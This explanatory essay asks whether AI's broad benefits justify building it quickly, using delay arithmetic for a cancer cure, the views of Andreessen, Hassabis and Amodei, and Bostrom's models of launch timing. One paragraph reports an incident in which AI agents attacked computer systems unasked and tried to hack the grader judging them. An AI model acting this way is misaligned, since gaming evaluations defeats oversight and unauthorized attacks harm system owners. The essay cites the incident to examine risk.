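# Does AI's power to improve almost everything justify building it quickly? The argument, and the reply that human intelligence could do the same work

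## How the argument runs from useful intelligence to rapid development

Intelligence goes into nearly everything people value, from medicine to music, and many people who build or fund artificial intelligence therefore argue that society should develop it quickly. Critics of that argument seldom deny that advanced AI could do a great deal of good, but they object to the hurry. They think human researchers, perhaps helped by narrower software tools, could bring the same gains with less risk.

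Pancreatic cancer is one disease that both sides want to cure. It killed 490,786 people in 2024, nearly as many as the 531,318 new cases that year, according to the Global Cancer Observatory's *Pancreas* (2026), a fact sheet from the World Health Organization's cancer agency. In the United States, about 13% of patients survive for five years, compared with 70% for all cancers, and PanCAN's *The 5-year survival rate for pancreatic cancer remains at 13%* (2026), a statement from a patients' organisation, describes progress as stalled.

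Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that ten years was impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). But if Amodei is even roughly right, delaying an AI that could end these diseases starts to look deadly. Introducing a podcast guest who disputes this reasoning, the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, said it implies that anyone who wants to slow such an AI down "is essentially letting people die".

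### The four premises

To get from the cure to the hurry, a supporter of speed has to establish four things:

1. Nearly every valuable activity depends on intelligence.
2. AI can supply more intelligence than people can, or better intelligence.
3. Without AI the gains would not come, or would come much later.
4. Waiting costs more than it buys.

It is hard to dispute that curing cancer depends on intelligence. Somebody has to work out which proteins drive the tumour, design a molecule that blocks them, plan the trial and read the results. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire others, and credits it with modern medicine, farming and industry. He questions whether it serves a species well in the long run, since horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens*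 has existed for about 300,000 and already faces dangers of its own making. But he concedes that it is useful for human ends. The premise therefore holds for curing cancer, though such a general capacity also helps people make weapons.

Several writers argue that AI can supply the intelligence. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers describing the good that AI might do, write that it "automates intelligence, and intelligence is what you need to build technology". In a 2024 letter, *The World Needs More Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that because human intelligence is expensive and artificial intelligence is cheap, it makes sense to commit even more to AI for problems as big as climate change. In *The costs of caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper notes that tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers work today. She expects that there could be hundreds of millions of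 much better ones, because whoever trains an AI system can run many copies of it. Essays by the investor Marc Andreessen and by Amodei extend the claim to most of human life.

If all of this is true, people should build AI at some point, but that doesn't settle when. Somebody who believes that AI will cure pancreatic cancer can consistently want it built in 2032 or in 2100. The case for building it quickly also depends on the claims that people alone would be much slower and that waiting does more harm than good. Even people who hope for the same cures disagree about these claims.

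Piper accepts that people alone would take far longer, but denies that this justifies building AI quickly. She thinks that faster AI may be her grandparents' best chance of living more than a few more years, and that anyone who expects a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of the arrival of AI that can do researchers' work. She still wants developers to slow down, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seems to her too high. One reader who replied to Piper instead challenged the premise about human slowness, pointing out that nobody has to build a general AI to get the benefits eventually, because people could raise their own intelligence with drugs or other biotechnology. The same reader conceded half of the premise by admitting that this would take a lot longer.

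### What "AI" and "without AI" mean

These claims are more plausible for some kinds of AI than for others. Specialised AI does only one kind of task, such as forecasting storms or predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches capable people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is far better than the best people in nearly every field.

The boundaries of AGI and superintelligence are blurry, and some authors leave them that way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the best date for a launch without defining either term precisely. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a measurable definition. Their AGI matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they assess this with the kinds of test that psychologists give people, across ten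 areas such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours specialisation instead.

The conclusions that the cancer argument can support depend on the definition used. Hendrycks and colleagues measure the abilities of one educated person and leave out specialist know-how, so a system could get a full score and know no more oncology than an educated non-specialist. Piper assumes much more, since she imagines hundreds of millions of researchers, each better than the best humans.

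Specialised AI might contribute to a cure with far less danger, as many critics of haste hope. Matthew Barnett, who argues for acceleration in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, doubts this. He expects AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, to do much less for health than general agents that can stand in for workers across many jobs, because a treatment also needs manufacturing, distribution and delivery. He adds that the same usefulness makes general agents risky, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit. If he is right, relying on specialised tools would be safer, but the benefits would be smaller or come later.

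The counterfactual here is what people would achieve without AGI, and when. It includes what they would achieve with specialised AI. If chemists find a cure in 2045 using a protein-folding program, that cure counts as something people achieved without AGI.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out, and both sides appeal to it. Supporters of speed point to the patients whom an earlier cure would have saved, while critics often point to what else the money and talent used to build AI could have done. Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion of capital spending on AI between 2026 and 2031, as R&D World reported in June 2026. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) predicts a "fraught debate" in the next two or three years over whether the benefits of using vast computing power for medical research outweigh the costs.

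### The arithmetic of delay

The opportunity cost of waiting has a simple formula. Suppose that a cure saves *b* lives a year, that AI would find it at date *A*, and that people alone would find it at the later date *H*. Now postpone AI by *d* years. AI's cure arrives at *A* + *d*, unless people get there first at *H*. Patients therefore wait from *A* until the earlier of those two dates, and the number of lives lost is

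*b* × min(*d*, *H* − *A*),

where "min" stands for the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

Suppose, for example, that *b* is 500,000, *A* is 2032 and *H* is 2050. These are invented numbers, not forecasts, although *b* is close to the actual toll of pancreatic cancer.

| AI postponed by | Cure arrives | Lives lost (invented numbers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2033 | 0.5 million |
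| 5 years | 2037 | 2.5 million |
| 10 years | 2042 | 5 million |
| 18 years | 2050 | 9 million |
| 30 years | 2050 | 9 million |
| Forever | 2050 | 9 million |

If people would eventually find the cure without AI, delaying AI would lead to at most 9 million deaths. A five-year delay would still lead to 2.5 million deaths, the same number as if people alone would never have found the cure.

Another reader of Piper's essay was more pessimistic about human research and imagined AGI in 2035 and a cancer cure in 2040 instead of 2200. With *b* still at 500,000, never building AI would lead to 80 million more deaths, and a five-year delay would again lead to 2.5 million. The number of deaths from a permanent ban depends heavily on whether people would need an extra 18 years or an extra 160 to find a cure without AI, but the number from a short pause is the same in both cases.

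Fewer people do die in the early years of a delay if people get part of the benefit while they wait. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that by 2032 human medicine already saves 200,000 of the 500,000. Then 300,000 people die in each year without the full cure, 1.5 million die over a five-year delay, and 5.4 million die if AI is never built.

People are already improving cancer treatment without AGI. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Rasonque, a daily tablet that targets RAS, a protein that drives tumour growth in most patients with the most common form of pancreatic cancer. In a trial of 500 adults already treated for metastatic disease, median survival was 13.2 months on the drug and 6.7 months on standard chemotherapy (FDA, 2026). The drug is not a cure. Patients who live half a year longer and then die of the same disease barely change the yearly number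 of deaths, so one has to count years of life to see the gain.

Existing methods could do more against cancer as a whole. Sung, Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Global cancer statistics 2024*, cite an estimate that 48% of the world's cancer deaths are potentially avoidable, 33% through prevention and 15% through early detection and better access to treatment. That is about 4.7 million of the 9.8 million deaths in 2024, all potentially avoidable without new discoveries. But this reduces the harm of delaying AI only as far as governments and health systems act on it, and many of the means have been available for years.

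Delaying AI could also speed up human research by freeing money and scientists that would have gone into AI. If this brought the human cure forward from 2050 to 2045, never building AI would lead to 6.5 million additional deaths instead of 9 million. A five-year delay would still lead to 2.5 million, because the AI cure would arrive first, in 2037. An earlier human cure would lower that figure only if it arrived before 2037. If it arrived in 2035, for instance, the figure would be 1.5 million. The freed money and scientists might help more by producing partial treatments sooner. It is also far from certain that investors who gave up on data centres would put their money into oncology.

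The formula is crude in other ways. It holds *b* constant, whereas *Current burden, incidence trends, and future projections of pancreatic cancer in adults* projects a rise in yearly deaths from about 573,000 in 2024 to 1.27 million in 2045, so more people would die in each later year of a long delay than in the early ones. It also assumes that AI will succeed. If AI has only an even chance of finding the cure at date *A*, and otherwise adds nothing, the expected number of deaths from any delay halves. Slow trials and distribution need not change the result. If a cure takes three years to reach patients whoever discovers it, both dates move by three years and the answer stays the same.

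Supporters of speed often apply the calculation to all disease at once. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers AI that outperforms the best biomedical scientists at every step of research. It argues that if having this AI a year earlier would save more than 60 million lives, there would be a serious case for building it as fast as possible. In the formula, *b* is then more than 60 million and *d* is one year. *b* is this large because it includes roughly every death in the world, on the assumption that AI would prevent them all from date *A* onwards. The essay calls the scenario "a big assumption!"

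All of these figures measure only the harm of delay. To show that delay does more harm than good, one must also estimate its benefits, above all any reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone. Barnett, who is unusually specific about this trade-off, would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a ten-point reduction would save 800 million lives in expectation, far more than the number of people who die in a year. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, far fewer than the nearly one billion people who he thinks would die because a decade's progress was delayed. By the same reckoning, a five-year delay to the hypothetical cancer cure would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by a little over 0.03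 percentage points. The prospect of curing a single disease, even one this deadly, therefore cannot justify haste unless delay would barely reduce the risk.

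## The case for speed from everything intelligence can improve

Supporters of rapid development usually count every gain that greater intelligence might bring, including cures, cheaper energy and better teaching, and argue that a society without AI goes without all of them. Marc Andreessen, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have each made a well-known version of this argument, though they agree much more about the benefits than about how quickly to build AI.

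### From smarter people to a better world

In June 2023, Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he co-founded. The essay cites decades of social science as showing that smarter people do better at almost everything, and that they earn more, live longer, resolve conflicts better, bring up their children better and feel more satisfied with life. Andreessen adds that people used intelligence to create science, medicine, energy and art, and that without it "we would all still be living in mud huts". Because AI can augment human intelligence, he infers, it can improve everything that intelligence improves. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a "moral obligation" to ourselves, our children and the future.

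Andreessen thinks that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. As a claim about income, this is hard to believe, because it would mean that people whose ancestors lived on the equivalent of a dollar a day now live on $10,000 a day. But his argument doesn't need so large a number, since even a thirtyfold rise would be an enormous gain.

In May 2026 Andreessen still expected AI's long-term impact to be overwhelmingly positive, according to the summary of Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*. He also has more influence on policy now, because he advises the US President as a member of a council on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS.

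### Solving intelligence first

Hassabis put the same thought into a slogan when he pitched the AI company DeepMind to investors in 2010. His business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford University published by McDowell (2026), he explained that solving intelligence meant building AGI, and that "everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine, although he now expects much wider uses. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, but he decided that there were too many big questions for one lifetime, so he would build a tool to help the experts in all of them.

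Supporters of building AI quickly can argue that a tool that speeds up every science a little may do more good than a large effort in one, such as spending the money directly on oncology.

Hassabis, who became chief scientist of Google's parent company in August 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026), can point to AlphaFold. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in some fifty years of laboratory work. AlphaFold took seconds to predict a structure, and his company used it to predict about 200 million and gave the results away. By his count, three million researchers in 190 countries use the system. This is strong evidence that AI can save one field decades of work and that the benefit can spread widely, but weaker evidence for building AGI, because AlphaFold is specialised AI. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that there should be twenty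 AlphaFolds by now, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and cure it.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the most detailed forecast. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. That is a much higher standard than the well-educated adult whom Hendrycks and colleagues use. Powerful AI can work alone for days or weeks and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies on the machines used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines the country as 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

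AI's speed and the ability to copy it matter as well as its intelligence. A human genius takes decades to educate and can lead only a few projects at a time. A million copies of one excellent AI biologist, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as ten million people.

Faster thinking and more copies of an AI help in different ways. Suppose a project takes two years of thought and one year of waiting for cells to grow. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total from three years to 1.2, but even instant thought would leave the year of waiting. More copies can't make the cells grow faster either, but they can run a thousand other projects during the same year if there are enough laboratories.

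Amodei bases his forecast of what this country could achieve on how biology has advanced. He thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of its progress. Most are new techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Five to ten years at ten times the usual rate would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises the medical results he expects, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

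The forecast depends heavily on the factor of ten, and Amodei offers several reasons for it:

- The same few researchers often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
- The successful projects were often small and neglected, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.
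- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

This is decent evidence that biology is short of ingenuity, but it falls well short of supporting a numerical estimate. Scientists who make one great discovery also attract funding and gifted students, which helps them make another. The CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, because we know which bacterial curiosity proved useful and seldom hear about the ones that led nowhere.

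The result also depends on how much of biology speeds up. If the major discoveries account for half of progress, and the other half continues at its old pace, a tenfold increase in discoveries makes the whole field only 5.5 times as fast. The 50 to 100 years of progress would then take about 9 to 18 years. Amodei doesn't lower his estimate in this way because he believes that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

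He imagines millions of geniuses but doesn't choose a larger factor, because he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. Some discoveries have to wait for others, and researchers need to repeat experiments that take time. He finds a thousand years of progress in five to ten years easier to imagine, since much of the work could go on in parallel.

By September 2026 he was, if anything, more specific about dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He was now counting from the time of writing, which puts the cures between 2031 and 2036, whereas in 2024 he had counted from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that might be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens his essays by asserting AI's great potential without arguing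 for it. That is fair to the opening of the September essay, but not to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei gives his reasons.

### Whether what helps one person helps everyone

Andreessen's statistics compare people with one another, so they may partly measure success in competition. An applicant who becomes cleverer has a better chance of getting one of a medical school's 100 places, but if all the applicants become cleverer by the same amount, the school still admits 100 people, and probably the same 100. Rudolf and Florence, who share much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, accept that intelligence is partly a "positional good", one whose value depends on having more of it than other people. They cite an estimate that one standard deviation more intelligence raises a person's odds of reporting happiness by 11%. The estimate doesn't show how much of that gain would remain if everybody became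 more intelligent together.

Several items on Andreessen's list look positional, including occupational status, leadership and some part of income. Others, such as health and reading, don't, because people can become healthier or read better without making their neighbours worse off.

The distinction matters more if Andreessen is right that AI's makers will sell it to everyone on Earth because that is how they will earn the most. Hardly anyone would then gain a lasting edge over anyone else, and the only benefits left would be those that don't come from outdoing other people.

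But comparisons between individuals can also understate how useful intelligence is. A brilliant researcher who develops a vaccine may earn a good salary, while millions of strangers live longer. A study that compares clever people with less clever ones will miss this benefit, because both groups get the vaccine. So these comparisons could overstate or understate the value of intelligence, and they can't establish how much a whole society would gain from having more of it.

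They also describe people who are intelligent themselves, whereas most people would only have access to an intelligent machine, and would still have to ask it sensible questions and act on the answers. Rudolf and Florence reply that even a president in mental decline might make decent decisions with smart advisers, and that AI could give everyone advisers as good. They add that an AI's competence might be easier to verify than a human adviser's.

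Andreessen's historical evidence avoids the problem of competition because it concerns whole societies. Rudolf and Florence similarly write that human wellbeing stagnated, fluctuated or rose very slowly before the industrial revolution, and that every measure with a good long-term record rose sharply afterwards. Competition for rank can't explain gains across a whole population, because one person can rise in rank only if another falls.

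The record less clearly shows the value of being smarter. People in 1900 had more accumulated knowledge, energy and colleagues than people in 1700, but not much better brains. In Rudolf and Florence's account, people had ideas, the ideas made societies richer, and richer societies could feed more people, who had more ideas. If that is right, the number of minds mattered a great deal, and history supports Amodei's argument about millions of AI copies better than Andreessen's comparison of smart individuals with less smart ones.

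### Whether broad benefits call for an early start

Even if AI would improve nearly everything, that doesn't settle when to build it, and none of these three men argues for building it quickly for that reason alone.

Andreessen comes closest to making this argument. He wants the United States to drive AI into its economy and society as fast as it can, partly for the sake of productivity. But he explains the urgency mostly in terms of China. He considers a Chinese victory in a contest for global AI dominance the greatest risk of all. If China had no AI industry, the moral obligation he describes would remain, but he would have much less reason to hurry. In an interview, *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he also argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation. Building better models sooner would not by itself remove those barriers.

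Hassabis would have preferred to go slower. He told the Stanford audience that he would ideally have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best scientists could criticise each other's ideas and try to understand each step. AGI might then have come ten years later, but society wouldn't have had to wait for all the benefits, because researchers could have split off specialised systems to work on diseases along the way. He says the commercial success of chatbots made this impossible and started the present race. Amodei calls building the technology too fast "reckless" and now wants companies to slow the growth of its capabilities.

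Defenders of speed can reply that the gains compound, so an early start is worth much more than the benefits of the first few years. Rudolf and Florence describe a loop that might work this way, in which wealth pays for energy, energy runs more AI systems, the systems produce ideas, and the ideas create more wealth. They think this loop could replace the older one that ran on population growth, since the world's population will probably be shrinking by the end of the century. Andreessen imagines a similar cycle in which higher productivity lowers prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend, and the spending creates new industries.

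To see how much compounding adds, suppose income doubles every 35 years without AI and every five years with it. These numbers are invented. The table gives income as a multiple of its 2030 level.

| Year | AI starts in 2030 | AI starts in 2035 | Shortfall from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2040 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2050 | 16 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| 2060 | 64 | 35.3 | 28.7 |

In 2060 alone, the five-year wait costs almost 29 times 2030's income. The defenders are right to point this out, as long as growth continues. But the society that waited is never more than about four years and four months behind. It reaches 16 times 2030's income in 2054 instead of 2050. That delay matters a great deal to somebody who will die in 2052 of a disease that a society with that income can cure, but it matters less to people born in 2080. If growth eventually levels off, the society that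 waited catches up.

Compounding is also a reason for caution. Rudolf and Florence group self-improving AI with nuclear reactions and epidemics, which are powerful because they are self-reinforcing, and they think it is unclear at best whether anyone could control such a system with current technology. If AI does improve itself quickly, a year's delay forgoes more benefits, but developers also have less time to notice and correct a mistake.

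### How the enthusiasts differ on danger

Andreessen thinks there is almost nothing to correct. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, that evolution has not shaped it to fight for survival, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis, and he compares their movement to an apocalyptic cult. He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he expects existing laws and defensive uses of AI to cope with them.

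A computer program doesn't have to be alive to do things nobody wanted. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader judging their performance. The incident counts against Andreessen's assurance that people control these systems because they built them, though nobody was hurt and it doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction. It also partly meets his demand for something testable, since developers can check how often agents behave like this and whether the problem gets worse as they become more capable.

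The word "cult" also doesn't fit the people who worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They could all be wrong, and a survey of opinions doesn't measure risk, but it does show that the fear is common among people who know the technology well.

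Amodei shares the fear. He wrote in 2024 that the risks were the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, and in 2026 he listed losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among them. His hopes for AI are about as large as Andreessen's, so the size of the benefits each man expects can't explain why Amodei wants to slow down and Andreessen doesn't.

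## The case for speed from the people who die each year

Anyone who shares both Amodei's hopes and his fears has to decide how much danger the benefits are worth. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, put numbers on that decision in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He found that people alive today could gain from an early launch even if it had a high chance of killing them all.

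Bostrom's argument starts with the people who will die anyway. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day, or 62 million a year. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

He thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison other critics have made. A patient with badly diseased arteries may have only months to live, and an operation could add many years to their life or kill them. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how much life it would add and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

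The comparison treats humanity as a single patient who either recovers or dies, so Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves for future work the impersonal view, which also counts people who might come to exist.

### When the gamble lengthens life

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, which is roughly the gap between the worldwide life expectancy of 73 and the median age of a little over 30. If it were launched, he assumes that medicine would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in rich countries, and somebody who faced that risk forever would live another 1,400 years on average.

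If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. The launch therefore lengthens life, on average, if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even at a 90% risk of extinction, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40. Bostrom told readers on LessWrong that a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, but that he doesn't mean such a risk is acceptable. He also admitted picking the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily.

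On this reasoning, a much smaller gain would still justify a large risk. If success gave the average person 60 more years instead of 40, the risk threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%. So people who find 1,400-year lives absurd can't dismiss the argument for that reason alone.

The calculation assumes that everyone gets the treatment, but one LessWrong reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might. Suppose one person in a hundred gets 1,400 years and the rest, who would risk their lives for no gain, still get 40. The average after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the threshold drops to 25%.

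Another reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. That deal looks monstrous, even though it is better than a 97% risk of extinction in one way, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everybody starts with the same chance. These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but the calculation includes neither of them, so a rise in average life expectancy can't by itself make a launch right.

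### How long to wait for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, delaying AI is like a heart patient waiting for a better surgeon. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe every year, while people go on dying of other causes.

A simplified rule, which is not Bostrom's own formula, shows how to balance the two. Suppose that a fraction *m* of people die each year, that waiting cuts the remaining AI risk at a yearly rate *k*, and that life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count. If the risk is now *p*, another year of waiting lowers it by about *kp*. But a fraction *m* of people die during that year, and each of them gives up the 1 − *p* chance of surviving a launch today. The gain and the loss are equal when *kp* = *m*(1 − *p*), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

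*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, the yearly death rate, *m*, is 2.5%. If each year of delay also removes 10% of the remaining risk (*k*), the threshold is 2.5/12.5, or a 20% risk. At that level, waiting another year would cut the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 80% chance of a very long life, which averages out to the same two-point loss across the population.

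If the risk starts at 50%, it takes about nine years to fall to 20%. By then about a fifth of the original population has died. But the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch has risen from 50% to 64%, so the wait was worth it.

Bostrom's exact formula also counts the years before the launch and gives 9.4 years for this case. The table shows some of his other results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
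| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom's longest waits come when safety research moves at an intermediate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. One reader who recomputed the full table found a mistake in an extreme case, where the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year. Bostrom gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

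Bostrom's death rate is a bigger problem. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's roughly eight billion people. That is less than a third of the 2.5% in his model. He chose 2.5% because somebody who faced that risk every year would live another 40 years on average, but real people face a low risk when they are young and a high one when they are old. With 0.8% in the simplified rule, the best wait grows from nine years to about 19. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age. The right answer therefore lies between the two, which makes the case for speed weaker than his tables suggest.

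### Impatience, caution and better lives

The calculations so far give a year of life in the 34th century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year. This reduces 1,400 expected years to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 expected years to about 18. The threshold in the choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%.

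Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which is a reason to hurry. But most people are cautious about gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. To represent this caution, he makes each extra year worth less than the one before, at a rate from health economics. Doubling somebody's lifespan then makes it about 1.7 times as valuable.

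This table adds the assumptions one at a time, for an AI risk that starts at 50%.

| Assumptions | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No discounting | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Also, people are cautious | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

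Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest. The middle column supports this, but the right-hand column doesn't, because there the best delay jumps from nothing to 29 years and back as the assumptions change. Which column applies depends on how quickly safety research will reduce the risk, which nobody knows.

A decision-maker who is cautious in this way can still accept a large risk. In the last row, the cautious decision-maker whose risk falls by 10% a year launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

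When safety improves by 10% a year, the best wait depends more on how much longer people would live than on any of these adjustments. If a successful launch gave the average person 60 more years instead of 1,400, his undiscounted formula would put the best wait at more than 19 years. Someone who expects AI to produce good cancer drugs but no cure for ageing should therefore be willing to wait much longer than someone who expects both.

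### Fast to AGI, then a pause

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

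Suppose that AGI is five years away, and that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year both before AGI arrives and in the slower period after it. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, until the period of fast progress ends, and leaves a risk of about 20%. If developers could also choose how soon to reach AGI, they would do best to skip the five years and then take the same pause, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier and accept a risk of about 26% instead of 20%.

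The strategy depends on a burst of progress after AGI arrives. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one, but he assumed his rates rather than measuring them. The strategy also depends on developers being willing to stop when they have the most to gain from continuing, and he notes that the current leader is only a few months ahead.

Developers might also learn during the pause how dangerous their system is. Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests help, because developers can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. When AGI is five years away and the developers don't know how risky it will be, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another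 scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years but slightly raises the risk.

### If human medicine lowers the death rate first

The best wait also depends on the death rate without AGI, which critics of haste hope human researchers will lower. If researchers halved that rate, *m*, from 2.5% to 1.25%, the threshold in the simplified rule would fall from 20% to 11%, and the best wait would grow from nine years to 15.

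Halving the death rate hardly affects the choice between launching at once and never launching. Average remaining life without AGI would double to 80 years, but the threshold would only fall from 97% to 94%. Medical progress without AGI is therefore a good reason to wait for a safer launch, but it does little to justify never launching if AI really could give people 1,400 years.

Bostrom tries a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists, before anyone releases it. When AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the risk starts at 80% and people discount the future at only 1.5% a year, the best pause is 22 years.

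People could change their plans before the new medicine arrived. Bostrom thinks that if they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most of them could expect to be alive to benefit.

He doesn't think this is likely soon. New treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. In the meantime, systems just short of AGI might raise the death rate by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a major war. In a scenario where the death rate doubles, the best pauses are shorter.

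One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and counted this as another reason for any pause to come late. He still gave no probability. This is a serious gap because he accepts that a breakthrough in life extension could considerably postpone the best date to launch superintelligence, and the dispute with critics of haste is about whether people can achieve that breakthrough on their own.

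### How much risk economic growth would justify

The case for speed depends heavily on whether AI helps people live longer or only makes them richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. The AI also has a 1% chance of ending human existence in each year of use. Jones asks how long a society should keep it running.

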